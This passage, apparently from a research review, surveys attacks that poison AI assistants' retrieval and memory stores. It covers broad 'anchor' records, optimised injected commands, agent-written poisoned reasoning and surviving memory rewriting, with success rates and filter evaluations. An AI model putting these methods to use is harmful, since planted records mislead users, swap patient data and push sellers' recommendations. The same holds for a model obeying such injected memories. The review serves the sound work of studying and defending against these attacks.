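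The drop to 32% probably has more to do with long documents than with the original attack. The texts that Zou and colleagues planted were each a question plus 30 words, which fits easily into a chunk of 128 tokens (assuming the 128 refers to tokens), so they would not have been split. *Confundo* (2026) likewise finds that older attacks still work when a document is too short to need splitting. It also warns that a company that tests its system with the older attacks and sees weak results may gain a false sense of security.

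The evidence on hybrid search is mixed. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) ran 50 attacks on 67,941 posts from a security forum, using a newer OpenAI embedding model, text-embedding-3-small. Each attack planted two documents and succeeded only if both ranked in the top five. With embeddings alone, 38% succeeded. Adding BM25 cut that to 0%, because the attacker had tuned the documents only for the embedding model. When the attacker also tuned them for keywords, 20% to 44% succeeded, but that test used a sample of only 2,000 posts, so its results can't be fairly compared with the 0%.

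Hybrid search didn't help on a 2,000-article sample from Wikipedia. Both planted documents reached the top five in all 25 attacks, with or without BM25. Thornton counts none of these attacks as successes, because the documents also came up for 92% to 100% of harmless questions and his attacker wanted them to stay hidden. For a memory anchor, such frequent retrieval would probably be an advantage. Thornton's explanation is that security terms are rare in general articles, so the planted documents matched anything remotely related to security. That fits the idea that anchors work best when a store has few genuine records on the topic.

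Copying words from the query into planted documents works against both keyword and hybrid search. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, planted five documents for each of 623 science and health queries. A standard measure of how well the top ten results are ordered fell by 40% to 62% across BM25 keyword search, an older meaning-based method, and a hybrid of the two. On long queries, even documents built around two randomly chosen query words had a 39.5% exposure rate under hybrid search. A filter that rejects documents sharing too many words with the query can remove documents that copy the whole query, but it may also remove much of what people were looking for. Sung and colleagues did not test modern neural embeddings or examine the generated answers.

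Few of these experiments test planted texts against several good documents on the same question. In the main PoisonedRAG tests, the system retrieved five texts and the attacker had planted five, so almost all the retrieved text was planted. When the system retrieved more than five, genuine texts filled the extra places and the attack succeeded less often. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses a harder test, with one planted text per question, and reports better results than earlier attacks. But the genuine texts in such tests are whatever the search ranks next, and some may not answer the question. A company help centre with four correct pages on refunds would be harder to attack.

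## Experiments in which the attacker must get the record saved through ordinary use

When an attacker can't write to the store, the planted text has to survive the memory system's filtering and summarising before it can be retrieved. *InjecMEM*, by Tian and colleagues, comes closest to testing a memory anchor under these conditions. The attacker gets one exchange with the assistant per topic, can't see or edit the store, and doesn't know which embedding model it uses, but does have a copy of the language model that writes the answers. The planted text can also arrive through a compromised tool, for example in an email the tool returns, and the record stays in memory even after someone repairs the tool.

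### An anchor written without a copy of the search program

The main target was MemoryOS, which saves each exchange (the user's message and the assistant's reply) as one record. New records first enter a short queue of recent exchanges. When a record leaves the queue, MemoryOS scores it against the summary of each topic group, using its mix of cosine similarity and keyword overlap, and files it in every group where the score passes a threshold. To answer a later question, MemoryOS selects the best-matching groups and then the most similar records inside them. So the planted record has to be filed in a group that matches the question and then outrank the other records there.

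The anchor contains a long list of things people typically ask about, a label naming the domain, a few common keywords, and an instruction telling the model that assigns keywords which topic to choose. None of this depends on a particular embedding model, because the attacker relies on something any useful search program must do, such as placing a passage about fevers and coughs near questions about them. However, an attacker who writes the anchor by hand can't check how close it lies to the middle of the topic.

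To test it, Tian and colleagues filled the store with conversations that GPT-5 had written across 19 domains. They planted one record for the domain under test, asked about 50 questions on that domain, and repeated the process with ten random seeds. For comparison, they planted an ordinary paragraph about the domain with the same command attached. The table gives the retrieval rates.

| Domain and planted text | First question | First 10 questions | First 50 questions |
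|---|---|---|---|
| Health, ordinary paragraph | 55.6% | 36.4% | 6.6% |
| Health, broad anchor | 61.2% | 48.8% | 35.4% |
| Average of 19 domains, ordinary paragraph | 58.1% | 25.2% | 8.8% |
| Average of 19 domains, broad anchor | 61.4% | 42.6% | 35.4% |

The two texts did about equally well on the first question. The broad anchor's advantage appeared later, as the store filled up. The health paragraph was about exercise, diet and check-ups, so a question about an earache had little in common with it, and almost any saved conversation about ears would outrank it. (The paper describes the later columns as covering the first ten and fifty questions. The paragraph's health figures can't both be running averages of one series, since 36.4% of ten questions is 3.6 hits and 6.6% of fifty is only 3.3. They may come from separate runs.)

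Tian and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing number of records on the topic. But after planting the anchor, they added only conversations from other domains, so the new records on the topic were presumably the test questions, which the assistant saved as it answered them. A user who discusses health every day would add far more, so 35.4% probably overstates the attacker's success with such a user.

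The team also ran a smaller test with real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT. The system recalled the anchor for the first question in 64.7% of health cases and 60.0% of finance cases, close to the results with synthetic conversations. The team reported results only for the first question, which is the easiest for the attacker.

### The command that steers the answer

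The command attached to the anchor is a short string of tokens that makes the model produce a chosen output. Tian and colleagues search for this string much as GASLITE searches for its filler, but they measure the probability of the chosen output instead of closeness to a target embedding.

The attacker can't predict what else will be in the prompt or where in it the record will appear. So the search averages over several stand-in prompts, and over several positions in each:

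L(c) = average over i and p of −log P(y | prompt i with c at position p)

Here c is the command, y is the chosen output, and P is the probability the model assigns to y. A low L means that the command works in most prompts and positions. Five stand-in prompts were enough.

When the record reached the prompt, the model gave the chosen output 76.6% of the time. It never did so with a command tuned on a single prompt, and neither a plainly worded order nor a set of worked examples had any effect. The assistant's reply to the attacker, which is part of the record, may also have helped. In the paper's example, that reply was already the chosen output, so the later prompt contained an earlier case of the assistant answering this way.

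The end-to-end rate on MemoryOS, covering retrieval and use, is

0.465 × 0.766 = 0.356

or 35.6%. The retrieval rate of 46.5% is the mean of the three columns in the bottom row of the table, so it blends early and late questions. If the use rate stayed the same throughout, the attack would succeed on about 47% of first questions but only 27% of the first fifty.

On MemGPT, an agent that also saves its conversations and searches them by similarity, the attack succeeded end to end 18.1% of the time. The planted record was retrieved in 37.2% of cases and, once retrieved, used in 48.6%. The team had reused the command tuned for MemoryOS, although MemGPT lays out its prompt differently. They had learned the MemoryOS layout with a separate query that made the assistant print its own prompt. The claim that the attack needs only one exchange leaves out this preparation.

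The experiments used small models with public weights, mainly Qwen2.5-7B. A command tuned on that model worked 75.6% of the time on a version of it with extra training, but never on the 3-billion and 14-billion-parameter models of the same family. Tuning on the 1.5-billion and 7-billion models together raised the success rate to 36.8% on the 3-billion model and 64.2% on the 14-billion one. Transfer between families was harder, and a command tuned on Qwen and Mistral together failed completely on Llama. An attacker with copies of all three models can tune one command for each and string them together, which worked on 66% to 78% of retrievals, depending on the model. These methods don't help much against a closed model, whose weights the attacker can't get.

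Tian and colleagues chose a fixed insult and a refusal to answer as the attack's output because it gives nobody harmful instructions. They expect other outputs to work too. But a user would notice an insult at once, and making a model print one fixed sentence is a different task from making it recommend the wrong travel agency in words that suit the question.

### Why a command makes the record harder to retrieve

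The command also affected retrieval. With the same broad anchor, the average retrieval rate over fifty questions was 35.4% with the tuned command, 30.9% with the plainly worded order and 27.1% with the worked examples. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the extra text diluting the anchor's match with the topic, so they made the anchor long and the command short.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this more closely in *Isolated but Exposed*, while studying a different attack in which a malicious tool extracts a user's private memories. Each of the tool's replies acts as a search query that joins an anchor to a command. Adding the command moved the embedding away from the anchor's subject by an amount that varied unpredictably between anchors. Because every query carried the same command, queries about health and finance also became more alike and retrieved overlapping records.

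They then searched for commands that would both steer the model and leave the embedding alone, by minimising

L = (1 − α) × (loss for steering the model) + α × (loss for moving the embedding)

where α sets the weight of each goal. Every gain on one side cost something on the other.

Gao and colleagues tested queries rather than stored records, but an embedding model has to represent the whole text in both cases, so the effect probably carries over. A simplified example shows how large it could be. Take the anchor from earlier that scores 0.60 against each question, and suppose that the command points in an unrelated direction. If the combined embedding is 80% anchor and 20% command, then its cosine similarity to the pure anchor is

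0.8 / √(0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.97

and its score against the questions falls only to 0.58. With an even mix, the similarity is 0.71 and the score falls to 0.42. An average record on the topic scores 0.36, so most of the anchor's advantage has gone. Real embedding models don't mix texts this neatly.

One way around the problem is to separate the command from the anchors. Gao and colleagues' attack delivers the command once, into the assistant's short-term memory, and then sends only anchors. Another way is to replace the command with a false statement about the topic, like the false passages in PoisonedRAG, which steers the answer using on-topic words.

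### Records that the agent writes itself

In a third approach, MINJA, the attacker gets the agent to write the harmful part. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, used it against agents that save their past questions and reasoning and look them up as examples for new tasks. In one experiment, they tried to make any question about patient A return patient B's records.

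The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and appends a note claiming that A's data has moved to B's file. The agent repeats this claim in its reasoning, looks up B, and saves the question together with the reasoning. The attacker then asks similar questions, shortening the note each time, and the agent retrieves its own earlier reasoning as an example and keeps following it. Eventually the note is gone and the saved question looks normal, but the reasoning saved with it still leads to B. When a doctor later asks about A, the agent retrieves these records because they closely match the question, and it copies their reasoning.

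Dong and colleagues tested this on a health-record agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. For each swap, they sent 10 or 15 attack questions, mixed at random with 30 or 50 harmless ones. The agents produced the planted reasoning for 98.2% of the attack questions, and afterwards for 76.8% of new questions that mentioned the victim term. The latter rate ranged from 57.0% for patient numbers to 98.9% for shopping items with GPT-4o.

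The 76.8% figure is an end-to-end rate for a whole batch of planted records, whereas InjecMEM planted only one. The 98.2% figure is weak evidence about write rates in general, because the health-record and question-answering agents saved everything they did. The shopping agent saved only tasks that its user judged successful, but the user judging an attack question is presumably the attacker.

MINJA also requires all users to share one memory. Gao and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Claude tie each person's memories to that person's account, so an attacker who chats with either would poison only their own memories. Dong and colleagues suggest hijacking an account, which is much harder than asking questions. Some workplace products do have shared memories. Anthropic's Claude Tag, an assistant for Slack, serves everyone in a channel and keeps context for the whole channel. InjecMEM has the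 same limitation when the attacker types the planted text, but not when the text arrives through the victim's own tools.

The early records in MINJA contain an openly false claim that a careful reader could spot. *MemIncept* (2026) tries to avoid this by spreading the influence over several harmless-looking records. It uses a two-part evolutionary search, which makes many variants and keeps the best. One part looks for requests that together lead the agent to the attacker's outcome, and the other keeps each request close to what the victim is likely to ask. The paper reports success rates comparable to those of openly malicious records, and says that both automated filters and people had difficulty flagging the requests. The attack presumably depends on several of the records reaching the same prompt, which is harder when the agent retrieves only a few records.

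### Competition from genuine memories

How often MINJA succeeds depends on what else is in memory. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the patient swap on a health-record agent in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, using 50 wordings of the false note. They ran it first with an empty memory and then with six genuine records, two of which were about the targeted patient. The table gives the share of attacks in which the agent used the wrong patient's data.

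| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six genuine records | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six genuine records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six genuine records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six legitimate records stopped nearly all the attacks when the agent retrieved three records at a time. Raising the number of planted records from two to four made no real difference. This is the crowding effect on a very small scale, and retrieving more records partly undid it because that left room for the planted ones.

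The genuine examples also seem to have reduced the use rate, probably because they gave the model correct reasoning to copy from. In the bottom row, with GPT-4o-mini and ten places, planted text got into the prompt every time, as it had with an empty memory. But the attack succeeded only 38% of the time, compared with 62% when the memory was empty.

The experiment used only one pair of patients and one question, about the length of a stay in intensive care. The agent compared questions by edit distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Every character in a note attached to a question counts as a change, so the note lowers the question's similarity score more than it would with an embedding model.

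Dong and colleagues' tests only partly support Sunil and colleagues' expectation that the attack would be much harder in a hospital with millions of records. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of health records, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on a second set, and it barely changed in the shopping task. In their main tests, at least, the harmless questions had nothing to do with the victim term, whereas two of Sunil and colleagues' six records were about the patient under attack. A large store may therefore offer little protection if few of its records concern the attacker's subject.

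### Stores that rewrite what they save

InjecMEM and MINJA both benefit from systems that save text as it stands. Many memory systems instead have a language model pick out the facts worth keeping and reword them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed an attack to survive this, and called it *MemPoison*. (It has nothing to do with the benchmark *MemPoison*, which other researchers published the same year.)

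The first experiments tested older attacks. Each test agent held 2,000 genuine memories, and the attacker normally planted one record in a single turn. The table gives the share of 100 test questions that got the planted answer. If an attack had a trigger, every question contained it. The three figures in each cell are for a personal, a medical and a financial agent.

| Memory system | AgentPoison | MINJA | *MemPoison* attack |
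|---|---|---|---|
| Saves text unchanged | 72%, 51%, 43% | 45%, 6%, 29% | 99%, 94%, 92% |
| A-MEM | 31%, 8%, 6% | 26%, 11%, 17% | 89%, 90%, 90% |
| LangMem | 2%, 0%, 0% | 3%, 3%, 1% | 83%, 77%, 79% |
| Mem0 | 2%, 0%, 0% | 3%, 3%, 14% | 95%, 94%, 91% |

AgentPoison collapses because its trigger is a string of words with no connection to the harmful content, so the extracting model drops it as noise, saves it as a separate note or rewords it. MINJA's reasoning steps also get lost or split up. But MINJA also did badly in the store that saves text unchanged, with rates far below those Dong and colleagues reported, so the setting didn't suit it even without rewriting.

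The new attack addresses each way the trigger can be lost. It puts the trigger and the false content into one sentence that makes sense only as a whole, so that the extracting model keeps them together. It also disguises the trigger as the name of a person, place or organisation, because models tend to leave names unchanged when they reword a text. Finally, like AgentPoison, it tunes the trigger so that texts containing it cluster away from ordinary text. When Wang and colleagues removed the linking sentence, Mem0 still saved both parts in about half of attempts, but the planted record was never the first one retrieved for any question.

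Names of three tokens worked best, because longer ones got reworded more often. The attack also worked on newer models than most of the experiments above used. With GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and four other recent models, 82% to 89% of questions containing the trigger got the planted answer.

The trigger still has to appear in the later question, or in a document that the assistant reads while answering it, so this attack isn't a memory anchor. In one comparison test that is more relevant to anchors, the researchers typed in the false content with no trigger. Mem0 saved it in 97% to 100% of attempts, but it never ranked first for any test question, so the hard part was getting it retrieved for questions on other subjects.

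None of these experiments tests an anchor that covers a whole topic in a store that rewrites its records. InjecMEM's anchor covers a topic but depends on verbatim storage, and Tian and colleagues leave stores that rewrite records to future work. Such a store would probably shorten a list of sixty complaints to a line about the user's interest in health and discard a command made of jumbled tokens. A plainly worded false statement has a better chance of surviving, but it would match fewer questions than the full list.

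### Screening records before the model reads them

Tian and colleagues tested four filters on the records MemoryOS retrieved. Two were detectors trained to recognise prompt injection, and a third was a small language model acting as a judge. These three cut the end-to-end rate from 35.6% to between 26.7% and 29.8%, and they blocked almost no genuine records. The detectors read only the first 512 tokens of a record, and the anchor comes first, so part of the command may have gone unscreened.

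The fourth filter measured how improbable the wording was. It stopped the attack completely, but only at a setting that also rejected 71.8% of genuine records. It scored long records by averaging over windows of 512 tokens, so a short burst of nonsense in an otherwise readable anchor could go undetected. Scoring each record by its least probable short stretch might work better.

MINJA's text is ordinary prose, so a filter has to detect it by its meaning. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag suspicious questions. When the instruction described the patient swap, GPT-4o caught 131 of 135 attack questions on one set of health records but none in the shopping task. When the instruction was to flag anything risky, it caught 53 of 135 in the shopping task and 123 of 135 on the health records, where it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions.

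Sunil and colleagues gave each record a trust score between 0 and 1 before saving it. A guard model rated whether the agent's code was safe, whether it fit the question and whether the answer was correct. Further checks looked for dangerous code and for phrases that redirect one patient number to another. The score fell as the record aged, and the agent ignored records whose score had dropped below a threshold.

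The results depended heavily on which model did the rating. With GPT-4o-mini, no record scored above 0.4, and the system rejected all 23 that reached this stage, including harmless ones, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system accepted 82 of 151 records, 54 of which were poisoned.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that the threshold needs careful calibration. In the Gemini run, however, no threshold could have separated the poisoned records from the harmless ones, because the guard model gave all 82 accepted records a score of exactly 1.0. The scoring also compared the agent's answers with the correct ones from the dataset, an advantage it would lose in real use. For a deployed system, they suggest checking any claimed change of patient number against a trusted database. That could work for patient numbers, but few assistants have a trusted database of which travel agency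 a user prefers.

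## Experiments on which retrieved text sways the answer

Once a planted record reaches the prompt, it competes with the other records there to influence the answer. To study this, researchers put several texts in a model's prompt by hand, change one feature of them, and see how the answer changes. The best-known experiments used models from 2023, and newer tests have confirmed some of their findings and contradicted others.

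### Position in the prompt

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which answered the question, and varied that passage's position. The models generally did best when it came first or last and worst when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of questions correctly when given only the right passage, and 56.1% with no passages. When the right passage was in the worst positions among 20 or 30, the model was less accurate than with no passages.

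Newer work finds a less regular pattern. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found a pronounced dip in the middle when models failed to locate the relevant text, but position made almost no difference for some models, such as Mistral-Small-24B, when they did locate it. *Lost at the End* (2026) cites evidence that some model families favour early text and others late text.

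*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites a study in which position hardly mattered in realistic retrieval, because a bad position weakens misleading passages as much as useful ones. This is less reassuring about attacks than about average accuracy, because a planted record is a misleading passage and still benefits from landing in a good position.

Liu and colleagues measured whether a model can find the one useful passage, but an attacker cares more about which of two rival texts the model uses. Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar tested this in *What Gets Cited* (2026) by giving six models two product reviews at a time and recording which one the answer cited first. The reviews in each pair differed in only one feature, and the team ran 252,000 trials across 18 features. They report odds ratios, where 5 means the odds favoured one version by about five to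 one.

The odds ratio for the first position over the second was at least 1,795 on every model. But the two reviews in that test had the same facts, so little else distinguished them, and about 86% of all answers cited only one source. Position seems to be a very strong tie-breaker here, but it may matter much less when the records disagree.

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave models one document on each side of a yes-or-no question. Llama-3.1-70B was only 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the document that agreed with it came first. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that each position has less influence as the number of documents grows.

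Many systems list records in rank order, so a broad anchor would usually appear below any genuine record that answers the question directly. It would then have less influence on models that favour early text.

### Closeness to the question

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected contentious questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, along with web paragraphs arguing each side. They showed a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", and counted how often its answer agreed with each. Then they edited the paragraphs and ran the test again.

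Paragraphs won substantially more often when an added opening sentence said the text was about the question, even though that sentence contained no evidence. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had no effect or made paragraphs win less often. The planted texts in PoisonedRAG began with the victim's exact question to get retrieved, and the first result suggests that this opening also helped them sway the answer once they were in the prompt.

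Relevance still matters with newer models. In Vishwakarma and colleagues' tests, an on-topic review beat an off-topic one almost every time on all six models. A review containing the question's key terms also beat one without them, with odds ratios from 6 to 40.

Adding more of the question's words to a text probably helps only up to a point, because a text that already answers the question doesn't need them. Wan and colleagues found that adding keywords helped a paragraph win, but in the 2023 experiment that introduced generative engine optimisation, described below, adding keywords lowered a page's share of the answer.

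Covering many topics therefore weakens an anchor in both retrieval and answering. When someone asks about earache, a note on earache ranks above a long list of health complaints, and the note also looks more like an answer once both are in the prompt.

### Wording, evidence and claimed authority

Generative engine optimisation means rewriting web pages so that AI search products feature them more prominently. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, rewrote one of the top five Google results for each query and gave all five to GPT-3.5-Turbo. They measured how much of the answer came from the rewritten page, giving extra weight to sentences near the start.

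| Change to the page | Page's share of the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| Quotations added | 27.2% |
| Statistics added | 25.2% |
| Smoother writing | 24.7% |
| Sources cited | 24.6% |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3% |
| More keywords from the query | 17.7% |

The often-repeated claim that these methods raise visibility by "up to 40%" comes from the rise from 19.3% to 27.2%. Martinez (2026) points out in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* that this is a relative gain for a page already in the prompt. It doesn't mean that 40% more people will see the page.

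The gains also varied by rank. When the team added citations to all five pages at once, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115% and the top page lost 30%. That would help an anchor that barely makes the top five, although its share could still be small after a large percentage gain.

These gains have mostly not carried over to newer models. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested similar rewrites with GPT-4o-mini and measured how early the answer cited each page. Only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject area gave a significant improvement, and none of those were in question answering. Adding statistics moved pages down by 0.53 places on general web questions and 0.80 on debate questions. Putting a page first in the prompt moved it up by 0.87 and 1.54 places, respectively. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no rewrite gave a significant gain.

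The two experiments measured different things, since an answer can take more words from a page without citing it any earlier. The position-weighted results in *GEO* include the rise from 19.3% to 27.2%, so it is hard to accept Puerto and colleagues' argument that those results agree with theirs.

*Think Before Writing* (2026) is a fairer check because it used the same collection of queries as *GEO* and also measured visibility. Simple text edits did not consistently raise visibility on three newer engines. On Qwen-plus, they cut it from 5.20% to between 2.75% and 3.72%. The paper's own method, which optimises a page's overall features instead of applying a fixed edit, raised it to 10.17%. So wording still matters, but a fixed edit such as adding quotations probably won't work everywhere.

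Specific content seems to matter more than tone. Vishwakarma and colleagues found that models favoured reviews with technical specifications, supporting evidence and deeper coverage, but the size of the effect varied widely. For supporting evidence, the odds ratio was about 2 on GPT-5.2 and over 10,000 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the statistical fits behind these numbers produced warnings, so the very large ratios are best read as "nearly always". Reorganising the text into sections had little effect.

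Confident reviews also beat hedged ones, with odds ratios from 2.7 to 754. But the hedged example in the paper crams several qualifiers into one sentence, which is worse than normal cautious writing. The result therefore shows that clumsy hedging hurts a text, but not that an assertive tone helps. In the earlier experiments, rewriting text in an authoritative tone had little effect.

Naming an authoritative source can help retrieved text sway the answer. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's date of birth. They then labelled each table with an invented source and measured how far the labels shifted the model's answer. Models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers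 with higher circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

All the sources were fictional, so the models were responding to the type of source named in the label. An attacker can write such a label into a planted record unless the system records provenance separately. This is compatible with Wan and colleagues' finding that references don't help, because they added references inside a paragraph rather than naming the source of the whole text, as Schuster and colleagues did.

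### Repetition

Several records that make the same claim can sway a model even when they all come from one source. Naphade gave models documents that opposed answers they had already given. The documents were either different texts from the web or rewordings of a single document. Across four models, different documents changed 63% to 68% of answers, and rewordings changed 70% to 77%.

With only one or two documents, different documents worked better than rewordings, at least on Llama-3.1-70B. The rewordings overtook them as the number grew. An OpenAI model wrote the rewordings, and Schuster and colleagues cite earlier research in which models favoured text written by LLMs, so some of the difference could come from that preference rather than from repetition.

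*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) separates exact copies from rewordings. The researchers asked models to judge false claims about well-known facts, first alone and then with three supporting news reports from different invented outlets. The table shows the share of false claims each model judged true.

| Evidence in the prompt | Phi-4 | Gemini Flash | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 7% | 6% | 6% |
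| Three identical reports | 24% | 31% | 16% |
| Three reworded reports | 25% | 51% | 31% |

On both Gemini models, rewordings were much more effective than exact copies. They are also harder for a system to remove, because a simple duplicate check looks for identical text. When the researchers added a note about where the reports came from, Gemini Pro accepted none of the false claims, even with ten copies. But the researchers wrote that note themselves, whereas a deployed system would have to work out which records share an origin. The experiment doesn't test whether a model can do that.

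A small example with invented numbers shows how repetition can change the balance of a prompt. A user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant retrieves five records about travel. Two genuine records name the company's real travel agency, one planted record names the attacker's agency, and the other two concern a passport and a seat preference. The attacker then adds two rewordings of the planted record to the store. Their embeddings are almost the same as the original's, so they score almost as high and replace the two unrelated records in the retrieved set.

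| Place | With one planted record | With two rewordings added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Real agency (0.71) | Real agency (0.71) |
| 2 | Real agency (0.66) | Real agency (0.66) |
| 3 | Attacker's agency (0.60) | Attacker's agency (0.60) |
| 4 | Passport renewal (0.50) | Attacker's agency, reworded (0.59) |
| 5 | Seat preference (0.45) | Attacker's agency, reworded (0.58) |

At first, two records support the real agency and one supports the attacker's. Afterwards, three support the attacker's and two support the real one, although the planted claim still has only one source. The attacker doesn't have to remove the genuine records, which keep the top two places and the highest scores throughout.

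The attacker might not need to plant the rewordings. In a system that saves every exchange, such as MemoryOS, one reply recommending the attacker's agency becomes another record that names it. An anchor retrieved for many questions could produce several such records, though none of these experiments tested this.

In Naphade's data, models agreed with the majority of documents about 70% of the time, so they don't simply count records, either. Repetition had less effect when the prompt already contained a document on each side, which is closer to the example. In that setup, different documents influenced Llama-3.1-70B more than rewordings did, but rewordings still swayed some smaller models more in certain cases.

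Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the models' preference for a more credible one. Extra training cut this effect by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original source preferences.

### Conflicts with what the model learned in training

Models often follow a planted record even when it contradicts something they learned in training. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that in ClashEval, an earlier benchmark, models adopted wrong retrieved content over their own correct answer in more than 60% of cases. They did so less often when the error was more implausible. A planted claim that slightly overstates a hotel's price should therefore succeed more often than a claim that the hotel costs a million dollars.

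Resistance also depends on how confident the model is in its original answer. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Owusu and Feldman on numerical estimates, in which confident models could resist a misleading number even if their original answer was wrong. Models with low confidence were easy to shift even when they were right, so a planted record can displace a correct answer.

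Larger models seem to be swayed less by supplied documents, but the size of the effect is unclear. Naphade reports that these documents shifted an 8-billion-parameter model's answers about ten times as much as Llama-3.1-70B's. Across ten models, however, he fitted an average shift proportional to size^(−0.097), which predicts a drop of only about 19% between those two sizes. The two models come from different families, which could explain some of the gap.

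Resistance to retrieved text can also do harm, because a store often exists to supply facts that changed after training. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Gemini Flash accepted 6% of genuine updates when it saw the claim alone and 39% with three identical reports. For false claims, the rates were 6% and 31%. A model that ignored the reports would have avoided many of the false claims but missed the updates too.

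Training gives no protection when the model has learned nothing about the subject. The same paper found that models accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. Many facts in an assistant's memory, such as which travel agency a particular user prefers, are also things the model couldn't have learned in training. An attacker who plants a false preference therefore doesn't have to overcome an answer the model already learned.

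A model may also give an answer when the retrieved text doesn't settle the question. Schuster and colleagues gave models the option of responding that a question about conflicting fictional facts couldn't be answered. Qwen2.5-32B assigned that option an average probability of 59% when the tables had no source labels, but the three OLMo-2 models assigned it 1% or less.

### Anchoring on irrelevant numbers

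In psychology, "anchoring" means people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen, even if it is arbitrary. Language models show a similar effect. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) tested six open models and found that numbers in the prompt usually pulled estimates towards them, though the size of the effect varied a lot between models. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) used figures about loosely related or irrelevant things. Reasoning reduced the effect more than the other remedies, but none removed it.

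Anchoring experiments mostly only resemble memory anchor attacks. Researchers put an irrelevant number directly in the prompt, and it shifts the model's estimate. In an attack, a search program finds the planted text, such as a false note about a travel agency, and the text sways the answer because it appears to answer the question.

The experiments are more relevant when a user asks the assistant to estimate something. For example, it might retrieve a note about a very expensive hotel while working out a budget for a different trip. The hotel's price could push the estimate up even if the note is true, so a filter that looks for false statements would miss it. These experiments make that plausible, but they didn't test it with retrieved memories.

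### What fixed prompts leave out

Because the researchers choose what goes in the prompt, these experiments don't test whether a search program would have retrieved the text. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) notes that most research on optimising pages for AI search works this way. This setup lets researchers isolate the effect of a rewrite, but a rewrite that makes a text more persuasive can also make it harder to find.

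SAGEO Arena, an experiment that Martinez describes, included the search and reranking stages. Rewriting only the main text of pages made them about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 search results and 16% less likely to be in the top 10 after reranking. Final citations fell by 6%. The same thing could happen to a planted record. If a rewrite raised its use rate from 0.50 to 0.60 but lowered its retrieval rate from 0.50 to 0.40, the share of questions it swayed would fall slightly:

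0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25

0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24

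## What has been seen in deployed products

In a live product, the built-in search picks the records, and no researcher controls what else is in the prompt. Evidence from such products therefore reflects real attacks more closely than the experiments do, but it is less complete. Microsoft has counted attempts to plant text but has not tracked what happened next. Security researchers have completed a few attacks in situations they set up. Others have checked whether chatbots repeat false claims from the web.

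### Companies that plant their own recommendations

In February 2026, Microsoft described a practice it calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Most major assistants let a web address carry a prompt, so clicking a link can open the assistant with a request already filled in. Some websites use this for "Summarize with AI" buttons. Microsoft found that some of these buttons also included an instruction to remember the company behind the site as a trusted source. If the assistant follows that instruction, it saves the claim in its memory for a user who only asked for a summary.

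Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts meant to plant text in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies, including a security vendor, in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. Many were instructions to treat the company as an authority, sometimes on a named topic such as cryptocurrency. The most aggressive put a whole sales pitch into memory. A free code package called CiteMET and website plugins supply ready-made buttons, so a company needs no technical skill to try this.

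The figure of 50 is a count of attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many links it reviewed, how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the memory or whether any later answer changed. It says only that the results varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot, no longer occurs. The post also includes an invented story about a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier because of a poisoned recommendation.

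Microsoft also says the technique appears to be widespread, but a count of 31 companies can't establish that without a total for comparison. The count may also be too low, because it came from links in email and would have missed any button on a web page whose link nobody emailed.

These prompts are simpler than the memory anchors in the experiments. A line calling a company the best source on cryptocurrency would probably be retrieved for questions about cryptocurrency, but it doesn't list the many things people might ask. It doesn't need to list them if the assistant loads every saved memory into every prompt.

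Prompts pre-filled by a link also reach the assistant as if the user had typed them. Microsoft's listed protections for Copilot include separating the user's instructions from outside content. This separation would probably miss a pre-filled prompt unless the product also treats text from a link as outside content.

### Demonstrations on ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini

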